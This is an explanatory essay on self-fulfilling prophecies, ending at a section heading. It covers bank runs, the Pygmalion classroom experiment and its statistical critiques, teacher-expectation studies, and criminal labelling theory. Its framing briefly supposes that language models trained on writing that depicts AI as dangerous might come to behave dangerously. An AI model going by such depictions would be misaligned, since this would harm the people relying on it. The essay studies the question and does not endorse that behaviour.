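# Self-fulfilling prophecies, labels and media effects: what research on people shows, and whether it applies to language models

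## Self-fulfilling prophecies, media effects and how they are measured

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false at first, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Psychologists, criminologists and economists have since looked for such prophecies in classrooms, courts and banks. In the related field of media effects, researchers study whether films, news reports, television and fiction change what their audiences believe and do.

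Research on self-fulfilling prophecies and media effects is now relevant to a question about language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Some of that writing describes AI as dangerous, and some researchers suspect that models trained on it may come to behave that way. Whether research on people helps answer this question depends on what it found and how well the findings have held up.

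### The Thomas theorem and the Last National Bank

Merton started from what he called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The sociologists W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas published the sentence in *The Methodology of Behavior Study* in 1928. Their example was an inmate of Dannemora prison who had killed several people who were talking to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and thought they were insulting him. The deaths were a real consequence of his false belief, but they did not make the belief true.

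Merton's concept is narrower and covers only false beliefs whose consequences make them true. He wrote that the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that "makes the originally false conception come true".

Merton's parable is set in 1932 at the Last National Bank, which is flourishing until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". He thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, because predictions about Halley's comet, for example, do not alter its orbit.

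### A bank run in numbers

A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit, so it cannot repay everybody on the same day. For example, a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in 1 might hold 10 in cash and loans that will bring in 100 when they fall due. It is solvent, because its assets of 110 exceed its deposits of 100. But if the cash runs out before the loans fall due, a receiver takes over and recovers only 80 from them.

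If every depositor expects the others to stay, the loans are repaid, everyone gets back 1 with any interest due, and the expectation proves right. If every depositor expects the others to leave, each has reason to join the queue, because the first ten will get 1 each and the remaining 90 will share 80, about 0.89 each. When everyone joins, the bank fails, so this expectation also proves right, even though the loans are the same in both cases.

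Both outcomes are also stable. The cash runs out when more than ten people withdraw, so a sensible depositor withdraws if they expect more than ten others to do so. If five customers withdraw money to mend a roof or pay for a wedding, the bank can cover it and the other 95 have no reason to withdraw. If five customers stay at home during a run, the other 95 still use up the cash, and the five lose out by waiting. The bank moves from one outcome to the other only when the number of withdrawals depositors expect crosses ten.

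The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied the general form of such rules in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. When thresholds vary, a crowd can be much more fragile than the bank above. If one depositor leaves unprompted, another leaves after one departure, another after two, and so on up to 99, the first departure leads all the other depositors to leave.

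Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out what became economists' standard model of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. In a later exposition, *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007), Diamond gives an example in which depositors who don't need their money should still withdraw it if they expect more than about 56 per cent of all depositors to withdraw. He adds that a newspaper story about a bank's troubles can start a run even if many readers know it is inaccurate, because each may expect the others to act on it.

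Belief does not always have this power. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, put the limits into algebra. Let C stand for cash, D for deposits and L for the amount lent. Let θ be what each unit lent finally repays, and ρ the share of the loans' value that receivership destroys. A run can fulfil itself only while

(D − C) / L ≤ θ < (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L).

In the example ρ is 0.2, so the lower limit is 90/100, or 0.90, and the upper limit is 90/80, or 1.125. The bank's actual θ of 1 lies between them. Below 0.90 the bank cannot repay its depositors whatever they believe. At 1.125 or above, it can pay everyone even in a full run.

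Most American banks that failed seem to have been below the band already. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same three economists, uses historical newspapers to identify 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. A bank in the weakest tenth had a 59 per cent chance of failing after a run, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed. The cases closest to Merton's parable were 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11 per cent of these, about six, ended in failure, all at weak or fraudulent banks. Stronger banks borrowed from other banks, took in fresh money from their owners, or suspended withdrawals until the panic passed. Merton's mechanism is logically sound, but in the setting he chose, the rumour was usually either harmless or roughly true.

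### Black workers and the unions

The essay is best known for its bank example, but most of it concerns race in America, as Brandmayr (2023) points out in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In one example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they broke strikes and undercut wages. Shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took jobs from employers whose workers were on strike. The unionists then cited this strikebreaking to justify the exclusion.

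Merton looked to history to settle whether union exclusion or strikebreaking came first. He wrote that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. He gave no figures, so this is suggestive at best. Unlike in the bank run, the prophecy could come true without the workers accepting what the unionists believed about them, because exclusion changed the jobs open to them.

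### Telling a prophecy from an accurate forecast

When a teacher expects little of a pupil and the pupil does badly, the teacher may have caused the result or may simply have judged the pupil correctly. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for calling such a case self-fulfilling. First, somebody must hold a belief about a person or institution and act on it, and the action must make the belief true. Second, at least some of those involved must fail to see this and suppose that the belief merely reflected how things already were.

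We can test the causal condition by asking whether the outcome would have changed if only the belief had been different. A teacher's low expectation fulfilled itself if the pupil would have done better under a teacher with higher hopes, but was just an accurate forecast if the pupil would have done as badly anyway. This test also avoids a difficulty in Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be impossible to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. Biggs requires only that the crowd would have dispersed peacefully if the police had held back.

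It is unclear whether beliefs caused the behavior in Merton's own examples. Biggs asks whether white Americans denied Black children good schools because they thought them less intelligent, or whether that belief was an excuse for hatred and fear. If it was an excuse, correcting it would not have improved the schools. The same question applies to the unions, whose members stood to gain from having fewer competitors whatever they believed about strikebreaking.

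The conditions also exclude some similar phenomena. A teacher who only imagines that a favoured pupil has improved shows confirmation bias, because the pupil has not changed. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know that this is why they do it, so it is a convention.

A self-fulfilling prophecy also needs people to believe it. In 1971, President Nixon said he was counting on his optimistic economic forecast to fulfil itself. Merton, quoted by Brandmayr, was inclined to tell him that this works only for a prophet with widespread credibility.

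Even a credible prophecy can make itself false. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but did not pursue it, and it is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. Biggs gives an example from finance. Economists found that shares in small firms returned more than shares in large ones, investors bought shares in small firms to profit from the difference, and the difference disappeared. A public warning may likewise bring about what it warns of or help prevent it, and only evidence can show which.

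### Four routes from belief or story to behaviour

Other people may treat the person differently, as happened to the excluded workers. Similarly, a pupil who gets easier material because of a teacher's low opinion learns less, even if the pupil rejects that opinion. Biggs cites a street gang whose low-ranking members bowled well alone but badly with the others, who deliberately distracted them. Criminologists' idea of secondary deviance, rule-breaking that results from society's reaction to earlier rule-breaking, relies partly on this difference in treatment.

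The person may also come to believe the description. A pupil who believes he is bad at mathematics has a reason to spend less time on it. A belief can also have an effect without any decision, as when patients feel less pain because they think an inert injection is morphine.

In observational learning, people acquire a behaviour by watching someone else perform it. They can imitate what they see in a film or news report even if it contains no claims about its audience.

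Finally, a person's beliefs about the world may change. Someone who watches a lot of crime drama and concludes that the streets are dangerous might stay in at night, without copying anything on the screen. Similarly, a depositor who hears a rumour that a bank is in trouble might withdraw their money.

Several routes can operate at once, but they have different effects. If a label changes behaviour only through how other people treat the labelled person, it should have no effect when only that person knows about it. If the person's own acceptance of the label changes their behaviour, a label known only to them should be enough. Imitation should produce acts that resemble the ones imitated, even in details of method, whereas a changed view of the world could produce many kinds of behaviour, including caution.

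### Effect sizes and study designs

An effect size states how large a difference or association is. Three measures cover most of the research.

The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary around the average. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gain of 3 points is a d of 0.2. Groups that differ by such amounts still overlap heavily. Biggs explains that with a d of 0.32, 63 per cent of the higher group score above the other group's median, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. He also reports that placebo painkillers have an average d of 0.27 in clinical trials, where patients know they may be getting a dummy, and 0.85 in experiments where researchers tell them the drug is effective, which suggests that how firmly people hold a belief matters a good deal.

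A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. Suppose half of a school's pupils have a library card and half pass an exam. An r of 0.1 would mean that 55% of cardholders pass, compared with 45% of the other pupils. For two groups of equal size, a small r corresponds to a d about twice as large.

Relative risk is the rate of an event among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people not exposed. If 12 in 100,000 exposed people have an accident and 10 in 100,000 unexposed people do, the relative risk is 1.2. "A 20 per cent increase" and "two more accidents per 100,000 people" both describe this result.

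None of these numbers establishes cause. Pupils with library cards may pass because they were keener to begin with. An experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. But beliefs are hard to assign. In one caffeine experiment that Biggs cites, a third of the people who were given a placebo and told so still believed they had taken caffeine.

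Researchers cannot test many influences by experiment. They may not, for example, give people criminal records at random. Instead they look for a natural experiment, in which chance or a rule decides who is exposed. Bank runs have been studied this way. Merton noted that bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after federal deposit insurance began. But other banking laws arrived with the insurance, and the economy recovered. A better comparison is between states in the 1920s, when some insured deposits and others did not. According to an estimate that Biggs reports, insurance halved the suspensions that regulators attributed to runs, which were only a small proportion of all suspensions. Insurance seems to stop panics, but panics can explain only part of the fall in suspensions that Merton noted.

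### Why small studies exaggerate

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Journals have tended to publish positive results rather than null ones, which is called publication bias. If the null results are missing from a meta-analysis, its average can overstate the effect.

Suppose a story or label changes behaviour with a true d of 0.2, and a laboratory tests it on two groups of 20 people. Chance alone will typically throw the estimate off by √(2/20), or about 0.32. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least about 1.96 times that far from zero, which here means a d of at least 0.62 in either direction. Any significant result would therefore either overstate the effect at least threefold or get its direction wrong.

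If 1,000 laboratories ran the same study, about 92 would find a significant effect in the right direction, with an average d near 0.77. About five would find a significant effect in the wrong direction, and about 900 would find no significant effect. If journals published only the significant results, a meta-analysis of them would give a d of roughly 0.7 when the true effect is 0.2. Adding more small studies would not correct this overestimate. With 1,000 people in each group, a d of 0.09 is enough for significance, so nearly every study would find a significant effect and the average d would be close to 0.2.

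Statisticians call the two mistakes Type M errors, which get the magnitude wrong, and Type S errors, which get the sign wrong. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, 2014) recommends that researchers estimate the risk of both for their own studies. The exaggeration that the arithmetic predicts also appears in real data. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* drew thousands of random samples from one dataset on brain lesions. In samples of 30 patients, the estimated strength of the association averaged 0.26 when the result was significant and 0.07 when it was not. In samples of 360, the figure was 0.11.

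Flexible analysis makes matters worse. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if there is no real effect, and may in good faith report only that result. Preregistration prevents this because researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, so readers can compare the plan with the report.

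In a registered replication report, several laboratories repeat an earlier study under one protocol agreed in advance, and the journal commits to publishing whatever they find. This guards against publication bias because null results are published too. Pooling the laboratories' data also gives a far larger sample than the original study had. If the report finds a d near zero where the original found 0.6, the most likely explanation is that the original found a large effect by chance, although critics of failed replications often reply that the new laboratories did not recreate the original conditions.

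## Teachers' expectations and pupils' results

Merton's examples of self-fulfilling prophecies involved crowds and institutions. Psychologists have mostly studied a smaller version, in which one person's belief about another comes true. An expectancy effect is a change in one person's behaviour or results caused by another person's expectations of them. Researchers have looked for it mainly in schools.

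The American psychologist Robert Rosenthal began by studying laboratory experimenters, who he suspected unwittingly produced the results they expected. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (1968) describes how he gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. He told six students that their rats were bred from good maze-runners and the other six that theirs were bred from poor ones. The supposedly bright rats learned the maze better, and their handlers reported handling them more often and more gently. Rosenthal then tested the same idea on schoolchildren with Lenore Jacobson, the paper's co-author and an elementary school principal in South San Francisco.

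### The Oak School experiment

Oak School, as the researchers called it, drew most of its pupils from poorer families. Each of its six grades had three classes, for children of above-average, average and below-average attainment. In May 1964 the teachers gave an intelligence test to every child from kindergarten to fifth grade. The test was standard but new enough that the teachers did not know it, and the researchers had printed covers calling it the "Test of Inflected Acquisition". They told the teachers that Harvard was developing it to predict which children were about to make a spurt.

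The researchers then used a table of random numbers to pick about a fifth of the children. At the first staff meeting of the new school year, they casually gave the teachers the names, as if the teachers might be curious about the results. They did nothing else to the children, and to avoid doing harm, they did not predict that any child would fail. Since these "bloomers" were chosen at random, any advantage they gained beyond what chance could explain should have come from their teachers' expectations.

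The children took the test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966. The main comparison covers the year to May 1965, and Rosenthal and Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, give these average gains in IQ points:

| Grade | Number of bloomers | Bloomers' gain | Other pupils' gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
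| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

Popular accounts tend to quote the largest gain. *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015) reports that the youngest bloomers gained more than 27 points, but their classmates gained 12 points without any prophecy. The 19 bloomers in the first two grades accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the advantage over classmates in the whole school. Nine of them (47 per cent) gained at least 20 points, compared with 19 per cent of their classmates. The schoolwide advantage was about 7 points in the reasoning half of the test and 2 points in the verbal half, and the verbal difference could easily have been chance.

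A year later, the youngest bloomers, who by then had new teachers, had lost much of their lead, and the largest advantage was among children who had been in fifth grade when their teachers received the names. Rosenthal and Jacobson could only guess why. They also reported, in a footnote, that Rosenthal and Judy Evans had repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning, the girls at Oak School had gained most, but in the Midwest the boys gained and the girls named as bloomers did worse than other girls.

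### The dispute over the scores

The *New York Times* put the study on its front page in August 1967, before the book was out. Specialists in testing were much less impressed. Robert Thorndike of Columbia University pointed out that one class had an average IQ of 31 at the start, and that the average for all the children about to enter first grade was 58. He wrote that when a clock strikes thirteen, it casts doubt on every stroke that came before. The teachers' union leader Albert Shanker quoted that remark in *False Research vs. Public Schools* (1971).

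These were ordinary children, so the test was at fault. Snow (1969) explains in *Unfinished Pygmalion* that the publisher had no norms for IQs below 60, and that scores as low as Oak School's probably meant children were guessing or getting answers systematically wrong. Both impossible figures were for reasoning. One child's reasoning IQ went from 17 to 148, then to 110 and 112. Another child had verbal IQs of 183, 166, 221 and 168, although the norms stopped at 160. Six of the seven first-grade bloomers were in the two classes with the least believable starting scores.

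Random selection partly answers this criticism, because a bad test should misjudge bloomers and their classmates alike, adding noise without favouring either group. But noise is a serious problem when the result depends on so few children. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists five bloomers whose scores rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. Averaged over all 65 bloomers, those five rises come to about 7 points per child, as much as the bloomers' entire advantage in reasoning across the school. Jussim writes that the difference between the groups disappeared without these five children.

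Leaving out only the bloomers with strange gains is also unfair, because classmates with equally strange gains stay in. Snow and the statistician Janet Elashoff got the original data from Rosenthal and Jacobson and published a full reanalysis, *Pygmalion Reconsidered*, in 1971. According to *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter by Jussim, Snow's critiques showed that the whole effect depended on outliers and on scores outside the test's range.

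Snow also complained that about a fifth of the children tested at the start had dropped out of the data, and that the teachers gave the tests themselves and so could have coached the children. Perhaps most damaging, the teachers said afterwards that they had hardly glanced at the lists and could not remember the names. A teacher might act on an impression after forgetting where it came from, but names that the teachers never noticed could not have influenced them.

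In *The Self-Fulfillment of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1987), the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg asked how the study had become so famous when its central claim, about intelligence, had such weak support.

To defend the wider phenomenon of expectancy effects between people, Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 experiments in 1978. About a third had found a significant effect. Critics took this as proof that the effect was unreliable. Rosenthal's side answered that chance alone would produce significant results only about 5 per cent of the time. Unpublished failures could in principle explain the difference, but getting 115 significant results by chance would require about 2,300 experiments, nearly 2,000 of them unpublished. Selective analysis could reduce that number, though probably not to zero. However, the 345 experiments included work in laboratories and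 job training as well as classrooms, so they could not show that a teacher's belief raises a child's IQ.

### Eighteen experiments on IQ

Rosenthal and Rubin also suggested that some attempts to repeat the Oak School result had failed because the researchers gave teachers the false information too late in the year, when the teachers already knew their pupils. Raudenbush (1984) tested this idea on 18 experiments, including the original, in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. The average effect was d = 0.11, less than 2 IQ points. Five experiments found a significant effect, and in eight the other pupils did slightly better than the bloomers.

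Raudenbush then sorted the experiments by how long the teachers had taught the children before receiving the names. In the four experiments where they had not yet taught the children, the average d was 0.32, or nearly 5 IQ points. It was 0.26 after one week of contact and 0.08 after two. In the eight experiments with longer contact it was −0.04, which is no effect. Weeks of contact accounted for more than half of the variation between the results.

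The likely reason is that teachers who knew the children did not believe the researchers. In one of the late experiments, 61 per cent of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. Rosenthal said in an interview for Utne Reader's *Great Expectations* that teachers are more inclined to "roll their eyes" at a hopeful forecast if they already know the pupil.

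This pattern is better evidence for expectancy effects than the Oak School scores. If bad tests or luck had produced the positive results, we would not expect them to cluster where teachers knew their pupils least. Coaching does not explain all of them either. Among experiments with two weeks' contact or less, the average d was still 0.21 when the person giving the test did not know which children were bloomers.

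The results by age support the same conclusion. In the low-contact experiments, d was 0.31 in the first two grades, 0.04 in grades three to six and 0.25 in grade seven. Many American pupils moved to a new school in grade seven, where the teachers had heard nothing about them, which may explain why the effect came back. It should not have come back if the effect were larger in the first two grades simply because young children are more impressionable.

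The higher figures may be too high. The idea about timing came from some of the 18 experiments, so those experiments could not test it independently. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to be more persuasive; one falsified past grades and teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores. Larger experiments found smaller effects, and the overall result was not significant when Raudenbush weighted the experiments by size. One small study, by Pellegrini and Hicks, had a d of 0.85 when the testers knew who the bloomers were and 0.19 when they did not. Counting only the second figure would lower the average for teachers with no prior contact from 0.32 to about 0.24. A d of about 0.2 is probably a fairer estimate for teachers new to a class, falling to nothing within weeks.

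Whether that effect looks small depends partly on how it is presented. Rosenthal and Rubin devised a display that turns an effect size into success rates. If a school put children with above-median IQs in an academic stream, a d of 0.32 would mean that 58 per cent of bloomers and 42 per cent of other children got in. With the overall average of 0.11, the figures would be about 53 and 47 per cent.

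### From expectation to result

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) describes three stages. A teacher forms an inaccurate expectation of a pupil, the teacher treats the pupil differently because of it, and the pupil responds in a way that confirms it. The prophecy fails if any of these stages does not occur. A teacher may disbelieve the information about a pupil, believe it but still treat everyone alike, or treat the pupil differently without changing how much the pupil learns.

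Five early experiments measured teachers' behaviour as well as IQ. In the three where researchers gave teachers the names early, Raudenbush found that teachers treated the children differently and found some sign of a change in IQ. In the two where the names came late, neither happened. In one of the three, at an institution for children with intellectual disabilities, the IQs of the children with the favourable prophecy unexpectedly went down, possibly because staff gave more time to those who seemed to need more help. How staff treated the children seems to have mattered more there than what staff expected of them.

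Rosenthal proposed four ways teachers might favour a promising pupil. They may be warmer, give more feedback on the pupil's work, teach more or harder material, and offer more chances to answer. In a 1985 review by Harris and Rosenthal, warmth and the material taught had the strongest links with both expectations and achievement. Jussim adds that such treatment can work directly, because a pupil who gets harder material may learn more, or indirectly, by making the pupil more confident and interested.

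It is hard to observe how teachers' expectations affect pupils' results. At Oak School, the researchers had no observations of lessons, only teachers' accounts of them. They doubted that the teachers had spent more time with the bloomers, partly because in classes where the bloomers gained most, the other children gained more too.

Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, studied how teachers' expectations might affect achievement among 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms. They examined teachers' feedback in 19 of these classrooms, with 354 pupils. According to Hill and Jones, children whose teachers overestimated them got more feedback about their performance, but the study could not confirm that feedback connected expectations with achievement. A related German study by Gentrup and Rjosk found that one subgroup of first-graders, whose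 teachers' judgments of them were strongly biased, made unusually large or small gains in line with their teachers' expectations.

### Why most expectations come true

The Oak School experiment and later ones like it gave teachers false beliefs about their pupils. But teachers normally form expectations from what they see, so many of their expectations may be accurate forecasts.

In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), Jussim and Harber reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. They thought it unclear whether self-fulfilling prophecies, when they occur, do more harm than good.

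Most of the evidence that teachers' expectations are accurate comes from studies that observe those expectations without trying to change them. Researchers record what teachers expect early in the year and compare it with pupils' achievement at the end, so the later results can't have caused the expectations. They then adjust for earlier achievement, family background and often motivation. Any remaining link between expectations and achievement might be due to the teacher's influence.

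Jussim reports that this remaining link is typically 0.1 to 0.2, expressed as a standardised regression coefficient. This means that if a teacher's expectation of a child is one standard deviation higher than the child's record warrants, the child typically ends the year 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations ahead, or 1.5 to 3 points on a test scaled like IQ.

Teachers' expectations correlate much more strongly with pupils' results before the adjustments than after them. If the correlation is 0.6 before and 0.15 after, the influence of expectations accounts for a quarter of the link and their accuracy for the rest. Jussim estimates that accuracy usually accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters.

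The calculation is different for school grades because the same teachers award them. A teacher who thinks highly of a pupil may mark the same essay more generously, which changes the grade but not what the pupil knows. Jussim counts both this bias and real influence on pupils as expectancy effects, and together they make up about half of the link between expectations and grades. Studies that use only grades will therefore overestimate how much pupils have changed.

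The range of 0.1 to 0.2 could be too high or too low. Teachers notice things that aren't in any record, such as a child who has just begun to read at home. If that child does well, the adjusted estimate will include the teacher's accurate forecast as if it were influence. But an earlier teacher's expectations may already have raised or lowered the past achievement for which researchers adjust, and the estimate then excludes that influence.

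Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, goes further and makes the more contentious argument that people's perceptions of others, including stereotypes of groups, are mostly accurate. Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk (2018), in *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary*, agree that teachers are relatively accurate. But teachers can be right about most pupils and still be consistently wrong about some. The paper cites evidence that they favour children from richer families and expect too little of pupils with special needs. The findings on ethnicity and gender are mixed.

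### Fading effects and stigmatised pupils

Even small effects could become important if they accumulated over a child's years at school. In a later review, Jussim found four classroom studies that had tested for this. None found that the effects accumulated, and all found at least some evidence that they faded. In one of them, the Oak School experiment, the youngest bloomers' advantage shrank after they changed teachers.

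The main possible exception is pupils who already face a stigma. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects on record were among African American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement. Timmermans and colleagues also list several studies in which these groups were more susceptible to teachers' expectations. At Oak School, children of Mexican families gained more from being named as bloomers than other children did, but the difference was not significant, and fewer than 20 of the bloomers came from Mexican families. Pupils who have had little encouragement could plausibly respond more to it. But researchers who compare many subgroups will find some large differences by chance, and we can infer little from the average effect about how well these particular results would hold up.

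Jussim thinks the best evidence now suggests that high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, although early writers worried most about low expectations. Diagnostic labels may be an exception, because teachers trust them more than ordinary stereotypes and schools often apply them to the wrong children.

### What economists have added

Economists have recently looked for natural experiments in ordinary schools. Hill and Jones used North Carolina records from 2007 to 2013, in which teachers rated each pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale. Teachers gave these ratings after the state tests but before they saw the scores. The tests were multiple-choice and teachers did not mark them, so generous marking could not affect the results.

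Hill and Jones first estimated how optimistic each teacher was, using only the teacher's ratings from other years. Then they followed individual pupils as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised a pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. A future teacher's optimism did not predict present scores, as expected, since it could not have caused them. The gains did not last into later years, but pupils who kept the same teacher for a second year gained even more in that year.

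Optimistic teachers may be better teachers in other ways. If so, some of the 0.07 is due to their teaching and not to what they expect of a given pupil.

Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, used a national survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same high school student would go in education. Because the student's ability and background are the same for both teachers, differences between their predictions should mostly reflect the teachers. Students were more likely to complete college if their teachers expected them to. The method is clever but not conclusive, because a mathematics teacher and an English teacher may disagree about a student for good reasons.

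The same data show that expectations can be both accurate and biased. Teachers were too optimistic about students in general, but more so about white students than black ones. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* reports that white teachers in particular expected much less of black students than of similar white students. If optimism helps students, black students are at a disadvantage because they get less of it, even when their teachers' forecasts are more accurate.

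Other studies have measured bias directly. Michela Carlana (2019) found that gender gaps in achievement widened more in classes whose teachers had stronger implicit gender stereotypes, measured by how readily they associated the sexes with particular subjects. Outside schools, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied grocery workers whose shifts with different managers were close to random. Ethnic minority workers put in less effort under managers who were biased against them, and so seemed to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

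### Training teachers to expect more

If expectations affect results, raising expectations should help, and schools can try this without deceiving anyone. De Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf (2018) found 19 studies of programmes designed to raise teachers' expectations. Some programmes trained teachers to change their behaviour, some made them aware of expectancy effects, and others addressed the beliefs behind their expectations. Timmermans and colleagues give the average effects as 0.38 on teachers' expectations and 0.30 on pupils' achievement, in a measure almost identical to d. The kind of programme seemed to make no difference, but programmes worked better when the teachers supported them.

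An effect of 0.30 is larger than most estimates from ordinary classrooms. One reason may be that the studies varied greatly in quality, and weaker studies tend to find larger effects. Another may be that a programme that teaches better feedback or gives pupils more challenging work could raise achievement even if teachers' expectations stayed the same.

Christine Rubie-Davies, who has run training of this kind in New Zealand, studies what teachers expect of whole classes as well as of individual children. She and her colleagues compared teachers who overestimated, underestimated or accurately judged their pupils, and found that the teachers stayed in roughly the same order over three years, even though they taught different children each year. In a study of 42 teachers, she and Timmermans found that pupils did better in mathematics when their teachers distinguished less between strong and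 weak pupils. These expectations depend more on the teacher than on any one child, so a false report about a few named pupils would probably not change them. They also tend to come with a particular way of teaching, which makes it hard to tell how much the expectation itself contributes to pupils' results.

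## Criminal labels and reoffending

A criminal conviction is public and can affect a person for life, unlike a teacher's low opinion of a pupil, which is often private and seldom outlasts the school year. According to labelling theory in criminology, officially classifying people as delinquents or criminals makes them more likely to break the law again. If that is right, the label is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and courts contribute to some of the reoffending they are trying to prevent.

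### Labelling theory and its rival

The American historian Frank Tannenbaum, who had served a year in prison as a young labour activist, set out the idea in *Crime and the Community* (1938). He described boys who break windows, climb over roofs and steal from pushcarts. The boys see this as play, but their neighbours see it as wickedness and call the police. The arrest and hearing single the boy out, a process Tannenbaum called the "dramatization of evil", and he drifts towards the people who still accept him, who tend to be other boys in trouble.

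In *Social Pathology* (1951), the sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished between primary and secondary deviance, and later researchers use his distinction. Primary deviance is rule-breaking that leaves a person's view of himself unchanged, while secondary deviance results from society's reaction to the earlier rule-breaking. In one of Lemert's examples, a schoolboy is punished for a prank and then blamed for a disturbance he caused by accident. When the teacher starts calling him a bad boy, he resents it and begins to misbehave on purpose.

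Howard Becker added in *Outsiders* (1963) that a label such as "criminal" can become a "master status", which outweighs everything else people know about someone. An employer who learns that an applicant once stole a car may ignore his skill as a mechanic. Becker also pointed out that labels do not always match conduct, because many people break rules unnoticed and others are blamed for things they did not do.

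Criminologists usually propose three ways a criminal label could lead to reoffending. Labelled people may come to see themselves as criminals and act accordingly. Employers, landlords and colleges may turn them away. They may also lose law-abiding friends and gain lawbreaking ones.

Deterrence theory predicts the opposite. It goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who argued in the eighteenth century that people weigh the gains from crime against the likely punishment. On this view, someone who has just been through a trial has learned what the punishment feels like and so should offend less. Criminologists call this specific deterrence, to distinguish it from the way knowing that punishment exists deters everyone else.

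Both processes could operate at once, even in the same person. Studies that compare reoffending rates measure only the net effect. Boers, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Short-Term Impact of Formal Controls on Subsequent Offending* that a rise or fall does not show which process caused it. Reoffending might fall after a court appearance because the person fears punishment, or because the court ordered a drug treatment programme.

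The sociologist Thomas Scheff made a similar argument about mental illness in *Being Mentally Ill* (1966). He argued that much lasting mental illness is a social role, which people learn to play after others label them mentally ill. Critics replied that severe symptoms usually come before the diagnosis and are the reason for it. In the 1980s, Bruce Link and his colleagues proposed a more modest version. They argued that people grow up knowing that others look down on mental patients, so those who become patients expect rejection, keep their treatment secret and avoid company. Link found that people who expected more rejection were more demoralised and more often out of work, but only if they had been patients themselves. On this account, the label can make people lose jobs and friendships that would help them recover, but it does not cause the illness.

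### People who are arrested differ from people who are not

By the early 1970s, officials were already using labelling theory to justify keeping young people out of court, though few researchers had tested it. An early review, *The Effect of Labeling upon Youths in the Juvenile Justice System*, quotes the criminologist Malcolm Klein calling the theory "our most widely accepted, untested formulation".

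The theory is hard to test because police and prosecutors do not choose at random whom to send to court. Suppose that officers arrest 200 teenagers, of whom 100 are high-risk and 100 are low-risk. Whether or not they go to court, 60 per cent of the high-risk teenagers and 20 per cent of the low-risk ones will offend again. The officers judge risk fairly well, so they send 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk teenagers to court and let the rest go. Of the 100 sent to court, 52 will reoffend, compared with 28 of the 100 let go. Court would appear to nearly double reoffending, even though it has no effect in this example.

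Researchers can adjust for age, previous arrests and other recorded facts, but officers also respond to things that nobody records, such as a boy's attitude or the state of his home. In *Formal Processing and Future Delinquency* (1990), Douglas Smith and Raymond Paternoster compared juveniles whom officials had referred to court with others whom officials had diverted, or dealt with outside court. After an ordinary statistical adjustment, there still seemed to be a clear labelling effect. The effect disappeared when Smith and Paternoster also modelled how officials chose whom to refer, to account for unrecorded differences between the two groups.

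### Randomised trials with young offenders

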